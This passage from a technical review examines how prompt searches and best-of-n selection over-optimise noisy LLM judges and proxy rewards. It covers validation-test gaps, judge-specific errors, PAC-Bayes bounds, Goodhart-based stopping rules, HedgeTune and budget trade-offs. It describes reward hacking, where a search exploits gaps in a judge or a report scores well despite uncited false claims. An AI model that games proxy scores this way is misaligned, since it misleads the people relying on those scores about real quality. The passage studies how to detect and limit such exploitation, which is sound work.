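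Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap of 0.123 between the validation and test gains to selection under a noisy judge, in other words the optimiser's curse. The gap is about as large as one would expect from so few tasks. Calculated from the test results, the standard error of the difference between the two prompts' average rewards on 24 tasks is about 0.065. The gap is therefore just under two standard errors, in the direction expected from the curse. Part of it comes from the original prompt, which scored 0.030 lower on the validation tasks than on the test tasks and so made the improvement look bigger.

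The judge itself may have had less to do with the gap between validation and test gains. When Lumer and colleagues scored the components separately, the three citation measures gained nearly as much on the test tasks as on the validation tasks. The share of right answers rose by 12.5 points on validation but only 3 on a sample of 200 test tasks. With 24 validation tasks, 12.5 points is three answers. Because a wrong answer scores zero, those three account for roughly 0.1 of the validation gain and probably explain most of the gap.

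Two other results support this. The components from that second scoring imply a validation reward of about 0.850 for prompt 4, not far below the original 0.874. If judging error alone had inflated the first reward, the second should have been much closer to 0.781. In a separate experiment, averaging three scores for each report left a gap of 0.049, compared with 0.043 for a single score. There were only two runs of each kind, but the luck seems to come mainly from which 24 tasks the researchers happened to use. If so, a larger validation set would help more than scoring the same reports again.

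In the same experiment, when GEPA received only the total reward, without comments on each component, its prompts gained 0.040 on validation but lost 0.021 on 120 test tasks.

### Testing with the same reward

The test tasks were new, but the reward was the same one the search had maximised. The study therefore tests for overfitting but can't show whether a higher reward means better research.

The reward could easily differ from a report's actual quality. The citation measures are averages over the citations in a report, so a false statement with no citation doesn't lower them. A report could give the right answer with one well-supported citation, add unsupported claims without citations, and still get full marks. The reward also doesn't measure whether the report leaves out important evidence or relies on poor sources. There is no sign that prompt 4 made the agent exploit these gaps, and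 the reports stayed about the same length. But a prompt that did make the agent exploit them would have shown the same gain on all 500 tasks.

To check the judges, one of the researchers labelled 48 individual citations without seeing the judges' decisions. The usual judge agreed with the researcher about whether a page supported a claim in 80% of the cases compared, and it was too lenient in seven of the nine disagreements. This supports one part of the reward, but it doesn't show that the reward measures the quality of the whole report.

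### Why other studies found larger and smaller losses

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) used GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for two smaller models on five kinds of task, including hearsay rulings and competition mathematics. In 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on the test. Twelve of the prompts raised validation accuracy, and nine of those also raised test accuracy. The other three each scored one question lower on the test.

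*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports a much worse result. GEPA trained on 30 arithmetic problems, and over five runs its prompts averaged 34.0% on 50 test problems, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt.

| Search | Examples scored during the search | Test examples | Gain during the search (points) | Gain on the test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent, average of three runs | 24 | 500 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
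| 17 edited prompts, average | 14 to 32 per run | 30 to 66 per run | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Judging panel, better rewrite | 24 | 120 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Judging panel, worse rewrite | 24 | 120 | 4.2 | −2.5 |
| GEPA on arithmetic | 30 | 50 | 6.7 (one run) | −28.4 (five runs) |

The searches used similar numbers of examples, so sample size alone can't explain the differences, though it does explain why individual results are unreliable. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's runs on hearsay, accuracy rose from 76% to 96% on 25 validation questions, but on 49 test questions the number of correct answers rose only from 35 to 36. The new prompt corrected seven of the old prompt's test answers but got six wrong that the old prompt had got right.

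Their searches also had less chance to pick a prompt that scored well by luck, because each produced at most three rewrites. In eight of the 17 runs, the program returned the last prompt without selecting. Those eight gained 7.8 points on validation and 3.4 on the test, while the nine that returned the prompt with the best validation score gained 8.0 and 6.7. The comparison is rough because the groups covered different models and tasks, but selection doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap between validation and test gains. A more likely cause is that GPT-5 saw the validation questions and their answers from the second round onwards and could fit the prompt to them.

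Singh thinks GEPA fitted its prompts to a few clustered failures among the 30 training problems. That may be part of the explanation, but luck can't account for a fall this large. A prompt that is really 28 points worse than another will beat it on 30 problems only about 1% of the time, and the fall was an average over five runs.

The training and test figures are also hard to reconcile. The starting prompt solved about 33% of the training problems but 62.4% of the test problems. If the test problems were easier, GEPA's prompts should have scored higher on them too, but one set of runs averaged 34.0% on the test even though it included a run that reached 40% in training. Singh used a personal reimplementation of GEPA with no separate validation set, and also notes that some training scores for other methods are impossible with 30 problems. On a second task, logical deduction, GEPA's prompts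 and the starting prompt both averaged 79.2%. The arithmetic result is a reason to always test the starting prompt too, but it is weak evidence about what GEPA usually does.

### New examples

New examples are a fair check only if the search has had no access to them. In a separate test on hearsay questions, Mitra and Mahmud's optimiser reached 73.4% without access to the 64 test questions and 95.3% with it. Access to the answers produced a large gain here, but access to the answer key did not do so for the research agent.

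The tuning examples should also resemble the tasks the prompt will be used for. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects, then tested them on puzzles with five or seven. They also optimised prompts on arithmetic problems and tested them on other arithmetic datasets. On all six test sets, a small model, Phi-3.5 Mini, did worse with prompts from an existing optimiser, REVOLVE, than with a plain request to think step by step. Results on other models were mixed. REVOLVE had used a different model during the search, so the change of model may have caused some of the poor results. The research agent's test was easier in this respect, because its new topics came from the same news collection as the tuning topics.

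### A judge from another model family

A different judge might reveal consistent errors that new examples can't. Lumer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score the reports on 12 test tasks instead of the usual OpenAI judges. The gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the usual judges on the same tasks. With only 12 tasks, the difference between these figures means little, but the gain doesn't seem to be specific to the OpenAI judges.

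This check matters more when the search has no correct answers to compare against. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that uses only a judge's preferences. The model answers the same question under two prompts, and the judge picks the better answer. One prompt beats another if the judge prefers its answers more than half the time, and the best prompt is the one that beats the most others.

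Fifty prompts make 1,225 pairs, which would take too long to compare. The program keeps a probability distribution for each pair's win rate and chooses the next duel using random values drawn from these distributions. This favours prompts that might be the best and opponents they have not yet clearly beaten. The program also occasionally adds a rewritten version of the current leader.

How well this works depends on the judge. When two prompts led to different answers, Llama 3.3 picked the right answer 89% of the time on a puzzle about tracking objects, but only 59% of the time on a geometry task, where guessing gives 50%. With 20 candidate prompts for the geometry task, the search chose one that ranked about sixth to eighth. Claude 4.5 Sonnet picked the right geometry answer 87% of the time.

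For questions with free-form answers, Llama 3.3 both guided the search and graded the result, though for grading it was also given a reference answer. To check for bias, Wu and colleagues took ten prompts from their method and ten from SPO, an earlier search method that also relies on a judge, and had four other models grade the existing answers from these prompts on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Judge | Duel method's prompts | SPO's prompts | Difference |
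|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (original) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

Every judge rated the duel method's prompts higher, so its advantage is not specific to Llama 3.3. But the comparison can't show how much of either method's gain came from matching its judge's preferences. If both searches had learned to produce longer answers, and all five judges rated long answers higher, both columns would be too high and the difference between them could stay the same. An unoptimised prompt in the same table would have provided a baseline, but the judges' shared preference would still have affected the scores.

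The judges also used the same reference answers, so a wrong reference could mislead all five. If a reference omitted a detail, they might all accept the same false statement about it. In a small check for such problems, ten people compared 20 pairs of answers and broadly agreed with Llama 3.3's grades.

A second judge built on the same model is even less useful. Ji's panel had three agents, one told to doubt the claim, one to defend it and one to check its details, yet across six datasets the correlations between their errors were 0.52, 0.65 and 0.86. Judges from different model families can share errors too. In Lumer and colleagues' check of whether pages supported claims, Claude and the usual judge each disagreed with the human on nine of 45 citations. If these were mostly the same citations, Claude would have confirmed most of the usual judge's mistakes.

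### What a generalisation bound guarantees

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a prompt can do on new examples than on the ones used to choose it. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, study bounds of a type called PAC-Bayes. For a single prompt p and m examples, a simple version is

true error ≤ measured error + √[(log(1/P(p)) + log(m/δ)) / (2m)].

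P(p) is the probability that a language model assigns to the text of the prompt. The model must assign these probabilities without using the m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound then holds for every possible prompt at once, including the one the search picks. It therefore accounts for the possibility that the chosen prompt scored well by luck, however many prompts the search tried. The guarantee is weak for long or unusual prompts because their P(p) is very low.

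Madras and colleagues used a related formula to bound error rates in hate-speech detection, with 150 to 300 examples. The best bound was for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which a search chose by minimising the bound itself. With 90% confidence, the prompt's error rate was at most 46.8%, and its measured error on test examples was 11.2%. A 30-word prompt found by a search for accuracy had a test error of 14.1%, but its bound was 163%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Earlier bounds came within a few percentage points of the true error, but they used much more data, around 10,000 examples in one case.

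With 24 examples, the simple formula would add 69 points to the measured error even for the four-word prompt "Is this hate speech?". It is impractical for the research agent's 3,611-word prompt. If each word lowered the log-probability by as much as the words in the 30-word prompt did, bringing the margin down to 10 points would take about half a million tasks. Testing a prompt on new tasks needs far fewer. For one prompt fixed in advance and tested on 500 independent new tasks, a standard inequality gives a margin of about 5 points at the same confidence.

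Both guarantees assume that future examples come from the same source as the ones already scored and that the same rule scores them, so neither covers the judge's errors.

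## Deciding when to stop without seeing the true metric

If true quality peaks partway through a search, the searcher should stop at the peak but can see only the proxy score. Prompt searches usually end when a budget runs out or the score stops rising, and neither is closely related to when true quality peaks.

### A model with five possible answers

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi works through a case small enough to calculate exactly. A model can give only five answers, each with a fixed probability, a true quality and a score under each of two proxies.

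| Answer | Probability | True quality | Score, proxy A | Score, proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Both proxies are roughly right about most of the answers. Proxy A overrates answers d and e, which the model rarely gives. Proxy B overrates answer a, which is the worst and the most common.

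Under proxy A, answer e wins whenever it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995ⁿ. That is 4% for n = 8, 27% for n = 64 and 99% for n = 1,024. The best answer, c, wins if it appears and neither d nor e does, which has probability 0.96ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ. That is 55% for n = 8 but only 7% for n = 64. The same kind of calculation for every answer gives these averages:

| Answers drawn (n) | Score, proxy A | True quality, proxy A | Score, proxy B | True quality, proxy B |
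|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.000 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.000 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.000 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.000 |

Both proxy scores keep rising with more draws. With proxy A, quality rises and then falls, as in the experiments with gold reward models. With proxy B, quality falls from the start, because every extra draw makes it more likely that answer a appears.

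Waiting for the score to level off doesn't help. Suppose a program stops when doubling n adds less than 0.05 to the score. With proxy A it stops at n = 32, after quality has dropped from 0.68 to 0.49. With proxy B it stops at n = 4, when quality is 0.05, much lower than it would be with no search.

The team cannot tell from the proxy scores alone when to stop. If proxy A were a perfect measure of quality, its column of scores would look the same, and the team should draw as many answers as it can. To find the peak, a searcher needs some information about how the proxy and the true metric differ.

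### A stopping rule based on an angle

A limit on how far the learned score and the true metric can disagree is enough, at least in theory, to decide when to stop. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, turn such a limit into a stopping rule. They work with small simulated worlds, in which a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. They describe a policy by a list of numbers, η, that records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A reward function gives a value to each action in each state, and a policy's expected reward is the sum of these values weighted by η.

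A policy is therefore a point in a space, and a reward function is a direction in that space. The further a policy lies in that direction, the more reward it earns. The possible policies fill a convex shape with flat sides, and training starts somewhere inside it and moves towards the policy with the highest proxy reward.

The search is like someone walking east across a room of this shape, where east is the direction of the proxy. The true reward points somewhere within 30° of east, but the walker doesn't know on which side. In the middle of the room, every step east also gains true reward. At a wall, the walker has to turn and follow it, say at 50° to east. If the true direction lies on the other side of east, it is now up to 80° from the path, so each step still gains at least a little. The next wall turns the path to 70° from east. The true direction could then be 100° from the path,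 and a step more than 90° from the true direction loses true reward, so a cautious walker stops where the second wall begins.

In symbols, let J₁ be the expected proxy reward, πᵢ the policy after i steps, R₁ the proxy reward as a vector, and θ an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. The rule is to stop at the first i for which

[J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R₁‖.

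The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of movement. ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy vector, counting only the part that policies can affect, and it equals the gain per unit when no wall is in the way. On a path at an angle φ to the proxy, the gain is ‖R₁‖ cos φ, and cos φ is less than sin θ exactly when φ + θ exceeds 90°. In the example, sin 30° is 0.5. The first wall gives 0.64, so the walker continues, and the second gives 0.34, so the walker stops. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round. It would stop before the first step, when the gain per unit is greatest.)

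If the search always takes the steepest route, each wall it hits turns it further from the proxy direction, so its gain per unit of movement never increases. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the stopping rule then picks the point on the path with the highest guaranteed true reward.

They tested it on 30,400 cases with different worlds, rewards and training methods. Without the rule, true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the cases. With the rule, it never did, but stopping early often gave up a lot of true reward:

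| Simulated world | Average loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions between states | 10% | 0.1% |
| Branching tree | 21% | 9% |
| Grid | 30% | 21% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 37% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 43% |

The walker's position at the second wall explains the losses. If the true direction is on the same side as the turn, it is only 40° from the path, and walking on would gain 0.77 units of true reward per step. Stopping gives up this gain to avoid a possible loss of 0.17. In about four-fifths of the cases, true reward would not have declined, so stopping early could only lose reward. In the rest, a loosely fitted line (R² = 0.23) suggests that the rule broke even only if the decline was more than about a fifth of the full range of reward. The rule suits tasks where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement.

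The guarantee depends on the angle θ, which Karwowski and colleagues could calculate because they generated both rewards. If a searcher assumes too small an angle, the decline can be as bad as with no stopping rule. A walker who assumed 10° would follow the second wall, because 0.34 is more than sin 10° (0.17). Assuming too large an angle is safe but makes the search stop sooner than necessary.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which discusses the paper, objects that Goodhart's law is about proxies that break down completely in some situations, and that setting a limit on the angle assumes this doesn't happen. The theorem still holds, because a correct limit already accounts for every breakdown. But the objection is a good reason to doubt that anyone would know the limit, since a searcher would have to estimate it from ordinary cases, and most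 breakdowns happen in unusual ones.

The rule is harder still to apply to prompts. It measures change in behaviour, so a team would need to know how often the model produces each continuation of each possible text under both the old prompt and the new one. Even in the simulated worlds, the exact calculation was too large, so the researchers approximated it. The theorem also assumes exact values of the proxy reward, whereas a prompt search has only a noisy average over a few dozen examples. Finally, a rewritten prompt can jump to very different behaviour without the gain falling steadily first. The theorem's comparison of any two policies still holds then, but the stopping point may no longer be the best one.

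### Finding the peak with some true scores

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study best-of-n and assume that the searcher can get true scores for a sample of answers. Let u again be an answer's percentile by proxy score, from 0 to 1, so that the winner among n answers has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. If r(u) is the average true quality at percentile u, the winner's expected quality is

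f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

As n grows, the winner comes from ever higher percentiles, so the curve f(n) depends on how quality changes with the score. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four shapes, according to what happens at the two ends of the range:

| Quality at the lowest scores | Quality at the highest scores | True quality as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the score | Rises with the score | Improves throughout |
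| Rises with the score | Falls with the score | Improves, then declines |
| Falls with the score | Rises with the score | Declines, then improves |
| Falls with the score | Falls with the score | Declines throughout |

The table can mislead. With proxy B, quality rises from answer e up to c and drops only at the top score, so a team reading the table would expect improvement followed by decline. But the formula peaks at a value of n below 1, and the team must draw at least one answer, so it sees only the decline.

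f(n) can turn more than once even when true quality is bounded, although Khalaf and colleagues also state that it can't. In the earlier example of a judge with a fault that affects 1% of prompts, the winner's quality was 0 with one prompt, 0.99 with 10, 0.77 with 100 and 1.06 with 1,000. It rises, falls and rises again, and would still do so if quality were capped at some high value. f(n) does turn at most once if r(u) itself turns at most once, as it does for both of Wahi's proxies. Otherwise, a decline in f(n) doesn't prove that the best point has passed.

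Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the peak by solving for the n at which the slope of f is zero:

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

Suppose r(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰. Quality then rises with the score up to about the 95th percentile and falls to zero at the top. The integral for f gives n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100), which peaks at n = 10, where quality is 0.82. At n = 100 quality is 0.49, the same as for a single random answer, and at n = 1,000 it is 0.09.

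HedgeTune needs both the learned score and the true score for a set of answers, but only once, before the search is put to use. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that an LLM judge or a large reward model could supply the true scores. The method then finds where that model's score peaks, so it doesn't correct any errors that model shares with the learned score.

A small random sample of true scores may also be little help in locating the peak. With n = 100, half of the winners come from the top 0.7% of answers by proxy score, and a random sample of 100 answers will usually contain one of these or none. A team that can obtain 100 true scores should therefore choose many of the answers from the top of the proxy's ranking and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

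Instead of drawing fewer answers, one can select among them less strictly. Soft best-of-n picks one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero, every answer is equally likely, and when λ is very large, the highest-scoring answer is almost always picked. According to Khalaf and colleagues, true quality peaks at the λ for which score and quality are uncorrelated among the answers selected, so stricter selection helps as long as the higher-scoring answers among those selected are still better on average.

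They tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a proxy that equalled the true score except for the top answers, where they reversed the relationship. When the reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. Tuning also avoided the decline with proxies trained on a gold model's preferences. For the proxies that disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy.

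A team could use HedgeTune for prompts if it draws all its candidates in one batch and measures the true quality of some of them. HedgeTune would not work across several rounds, because the winner of each round changes which prompts the team draws next.

### Limiting how far behaviour can move

Some teams limit how far the system can move from its starting behaviour and don't look for the peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* derives what such a limit guarantees. Let M be the difference between the largest and smallest errors the proxy makes on any answer, where an error is the proxy score minus the true quality. If the search moves the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of KL, the average gap between score and quality changes by at most

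M · √(KL / 2).

The derivation has two steps. When a distribution changes, the average of a quantity with range M changes by at most M times the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of answers. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, this distance is at most √(KL/2).

A search can seriously reduce true quality even when it shifts the distribution only slightly, as proxy B shows. Proxy B's errors range from −0.05 to 0.90, so M is 0.95. Choosing the better of two answers shifts the distribution by 0.17 nats, and the bound allows the gap between proxy score and true quality to grow by 0.27. The gap grows by 0.23, close to the bound, and true quality drops from 0.31 to 0.18.

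The bound is not useful for longer searches, because above 2 nats it exceeds M, the most the gap can ever change. Best-of-n reaches 2 nats at about n = 19. For the bound to guarantee that the gap grows by no more than 0.1 when M is 1, the search would have to stay within 0.02 nats, which leaves little room for improvement. The bound also covers only the gap, so quality can fall without the gap growing if the score falls too.

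A limit on edits to a prompt doesn't give even this guarantee, because it doesn't limit the KL divergence, as the one-word change to the refund instruction showed. Wahi adds that one edit can replace a large block of text, and that small edits can add up over many rounds if the limit applies to each round separately.

Wahi's example includes a simple stand-in for a limited search, which can shift probability between the answers only in one fixed pattern and only up to a set amount. With proxy A, the limit keeps this search from concentrating on answer e, so it ends at a quality of 0.60, while unlimited best-of-n ends at 0.10. With proxy B, the limited search ends at 0.04, because the overrated answer was already the most common one and even a small shift was enough to exploit it.

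### Stopping rules in prompt search

Prompt search tools use simpler stopping rules. GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists rules based on the number of evaluations, elapsed time, lack of improvement and a target score, as well as ways to stop a run by hand. It advises users to make sure that a better validation score means better results on the real task, but for creative or subjective tasks it suggests using an LLM judge as the score. A rule based on improvement or a target score then depends on the same judge whose score the search is maximizing.

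A target score is a poor guide to when to stop, for the same reason as a plateau. With proxy A, a target of 0.78 would stop the search exactly at the peak in true quality, while a target of 0.93 would stop it when half of that peak quality is gone, and the scores don't show which target is right.

#### Fixed budgets

Many searches run for a fixed budget. In an example from *GEPA in depth*, part of the documentation for the popular prompting toolkit DSPy, a "medium" budget means about 12 rewrites for a program with two prompts and 100 examples. A budget limits how far the search can go, as the fixed number of ascent steps did for molecules and robots, but teams usually set it by what they can afford.

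How a search spends its budget also matters. The support team's 100 prompts with 50 messages each needed 5,000 grades. Suppose all the error in the scores is luck with the sample, so that four times as many messages halve its standard deviation. The team could divide the same 5,000 grades in other ways:

| Prompts tried | Messages per prompt | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality |
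|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| 50 | 100 | 2.75 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 50 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10.75 | 0.98 |

Trying 1,000 prompts gives by far the highest score and the worst result. This looks like over-optimisation even though the judge has no consistent errors, because every extra prompt makes all the scores noisier. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) similarly notes that noise from small samples disturbs the signal that guides a prompt search. It describes methods that race prompts against each other, deciding during the search how many evaluations each one gets. These methods reduce the noise in the leading prompts' scores but don't correct the judge's own errors.

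#### Plateaus

*Fusion is the New Mutation* (2026) describes a search over workflows, which combine several model calls. The search runs for at most 20 rounds and stops early if the five most recent validation scores show no relative improvement above 0.01%. With a tolerance this small, almost any upward fluctuation counts as progress. If the workflows have stopped improving and their scores differ only by noise, the oldest of five scores will be the highest only one time in five, so a rule that compares it with the later ones will usually let the search continue. The search keeps the best-scoring workflow found so far, so an obviously bad final round does no harm, but the workflow it keeps may have scored well by luck.

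Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, takes luck into account explicitly. In this system, language models propose trading strategies and test them on past prices. The score is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. After N trials whose scores have variance V, the program calculates a bar

B = √V · K(N),

where K(N) is roughly the average of the largest of N standard normal draws. K is 1.57 for 10 trials and 2.53 for 100. The bar estimates the best score that luck alone would produce. The program stops when the best score has failed to exceed the bar for several trials in a row.

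In these searches, the rule stopped after 8 or 9 trials and reached the same result as a full budget of about 100. In the main experiments, 36 of the 37 searches that used the bar ended with a finding of nothing reliable, while all 16 searches without it returned a strategy. On later data, no group of selected strategies had returns clearly different from zero. Stopping early therefore lost nothing, but any rule that stops quickly will do well when there is little to find.

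A search can lower this bar without finding anything better. Suppose 20 trials have a standard deviation of 1, which puts the bar at 1.90. Adding 80 trials that score exactly the average raises K to 2.53 but cuts the standard deviation to 0.44, so the bar drops to 1.11. A prompt search could do this by accident, because many of its rewrites are near-copies with similar scores. Gençay proposes two remedies, a minimum value for V and a rule that the bar can never fall.

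The bar would also need to change for prompts, because it is calculated as if all the variation in scores were luck, and prompts really do differ in quality. The support team's 100 scores had a standard deviation of 1.41, which puts the bar at 3.58, just above the average winning score of 3.55. The team would reject about half of its winners, even though the average winner is 1.77 better than a typical prompt. If the team used only the standard deviation due to luck, which is 1, the bar would be 2.53 and most winners would pass. A prompt that exploits the judge would pass either bar, because its high score is not luck.

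#### Checking as the search goes on

Another common rule is to stop when the score on a held-out set starts to fall. This is better than watching the search's own score because it can detect overfitting, but it can't detect that the search is exploiting the judge if the same judge grades both sets. The held-out set also becomes part of the search once a program uses it many times to decide whether to continue. Wahi recommends saving another, unused set for the end.

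A team that can measure the true metric even occasionally can use those measurements to decide when to stop. In experiments on keeping judges up to date, Kleinkop and colleagues used recent human scores to decide when to retune. With GEPA, the median error was 0.49 when the program monitored the last 20 human scores and 0.59 when it retuned on a fixed schedule.

The same idea works for stopping, with few measurements. Suppose a team uses proxy A and measures the true quality of 50 winning answers at each of n = 8, 16 and 64. The drop from 0.68 to 0.35 between 8 and 64 is about seven times its standard error, so the team will almost certainly notice it. The drop of 0.05 between 8 and 16 is about the size of its standard error, so the team may well pick 16 by mistake, but it would then lose only 0.05 in true quality. In a prompt search, the team can save the leading prompt after rounds 1, 2,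 4, 8 and so on, check each one against customers' accounts on 50 new messages, and keep the one that does best.
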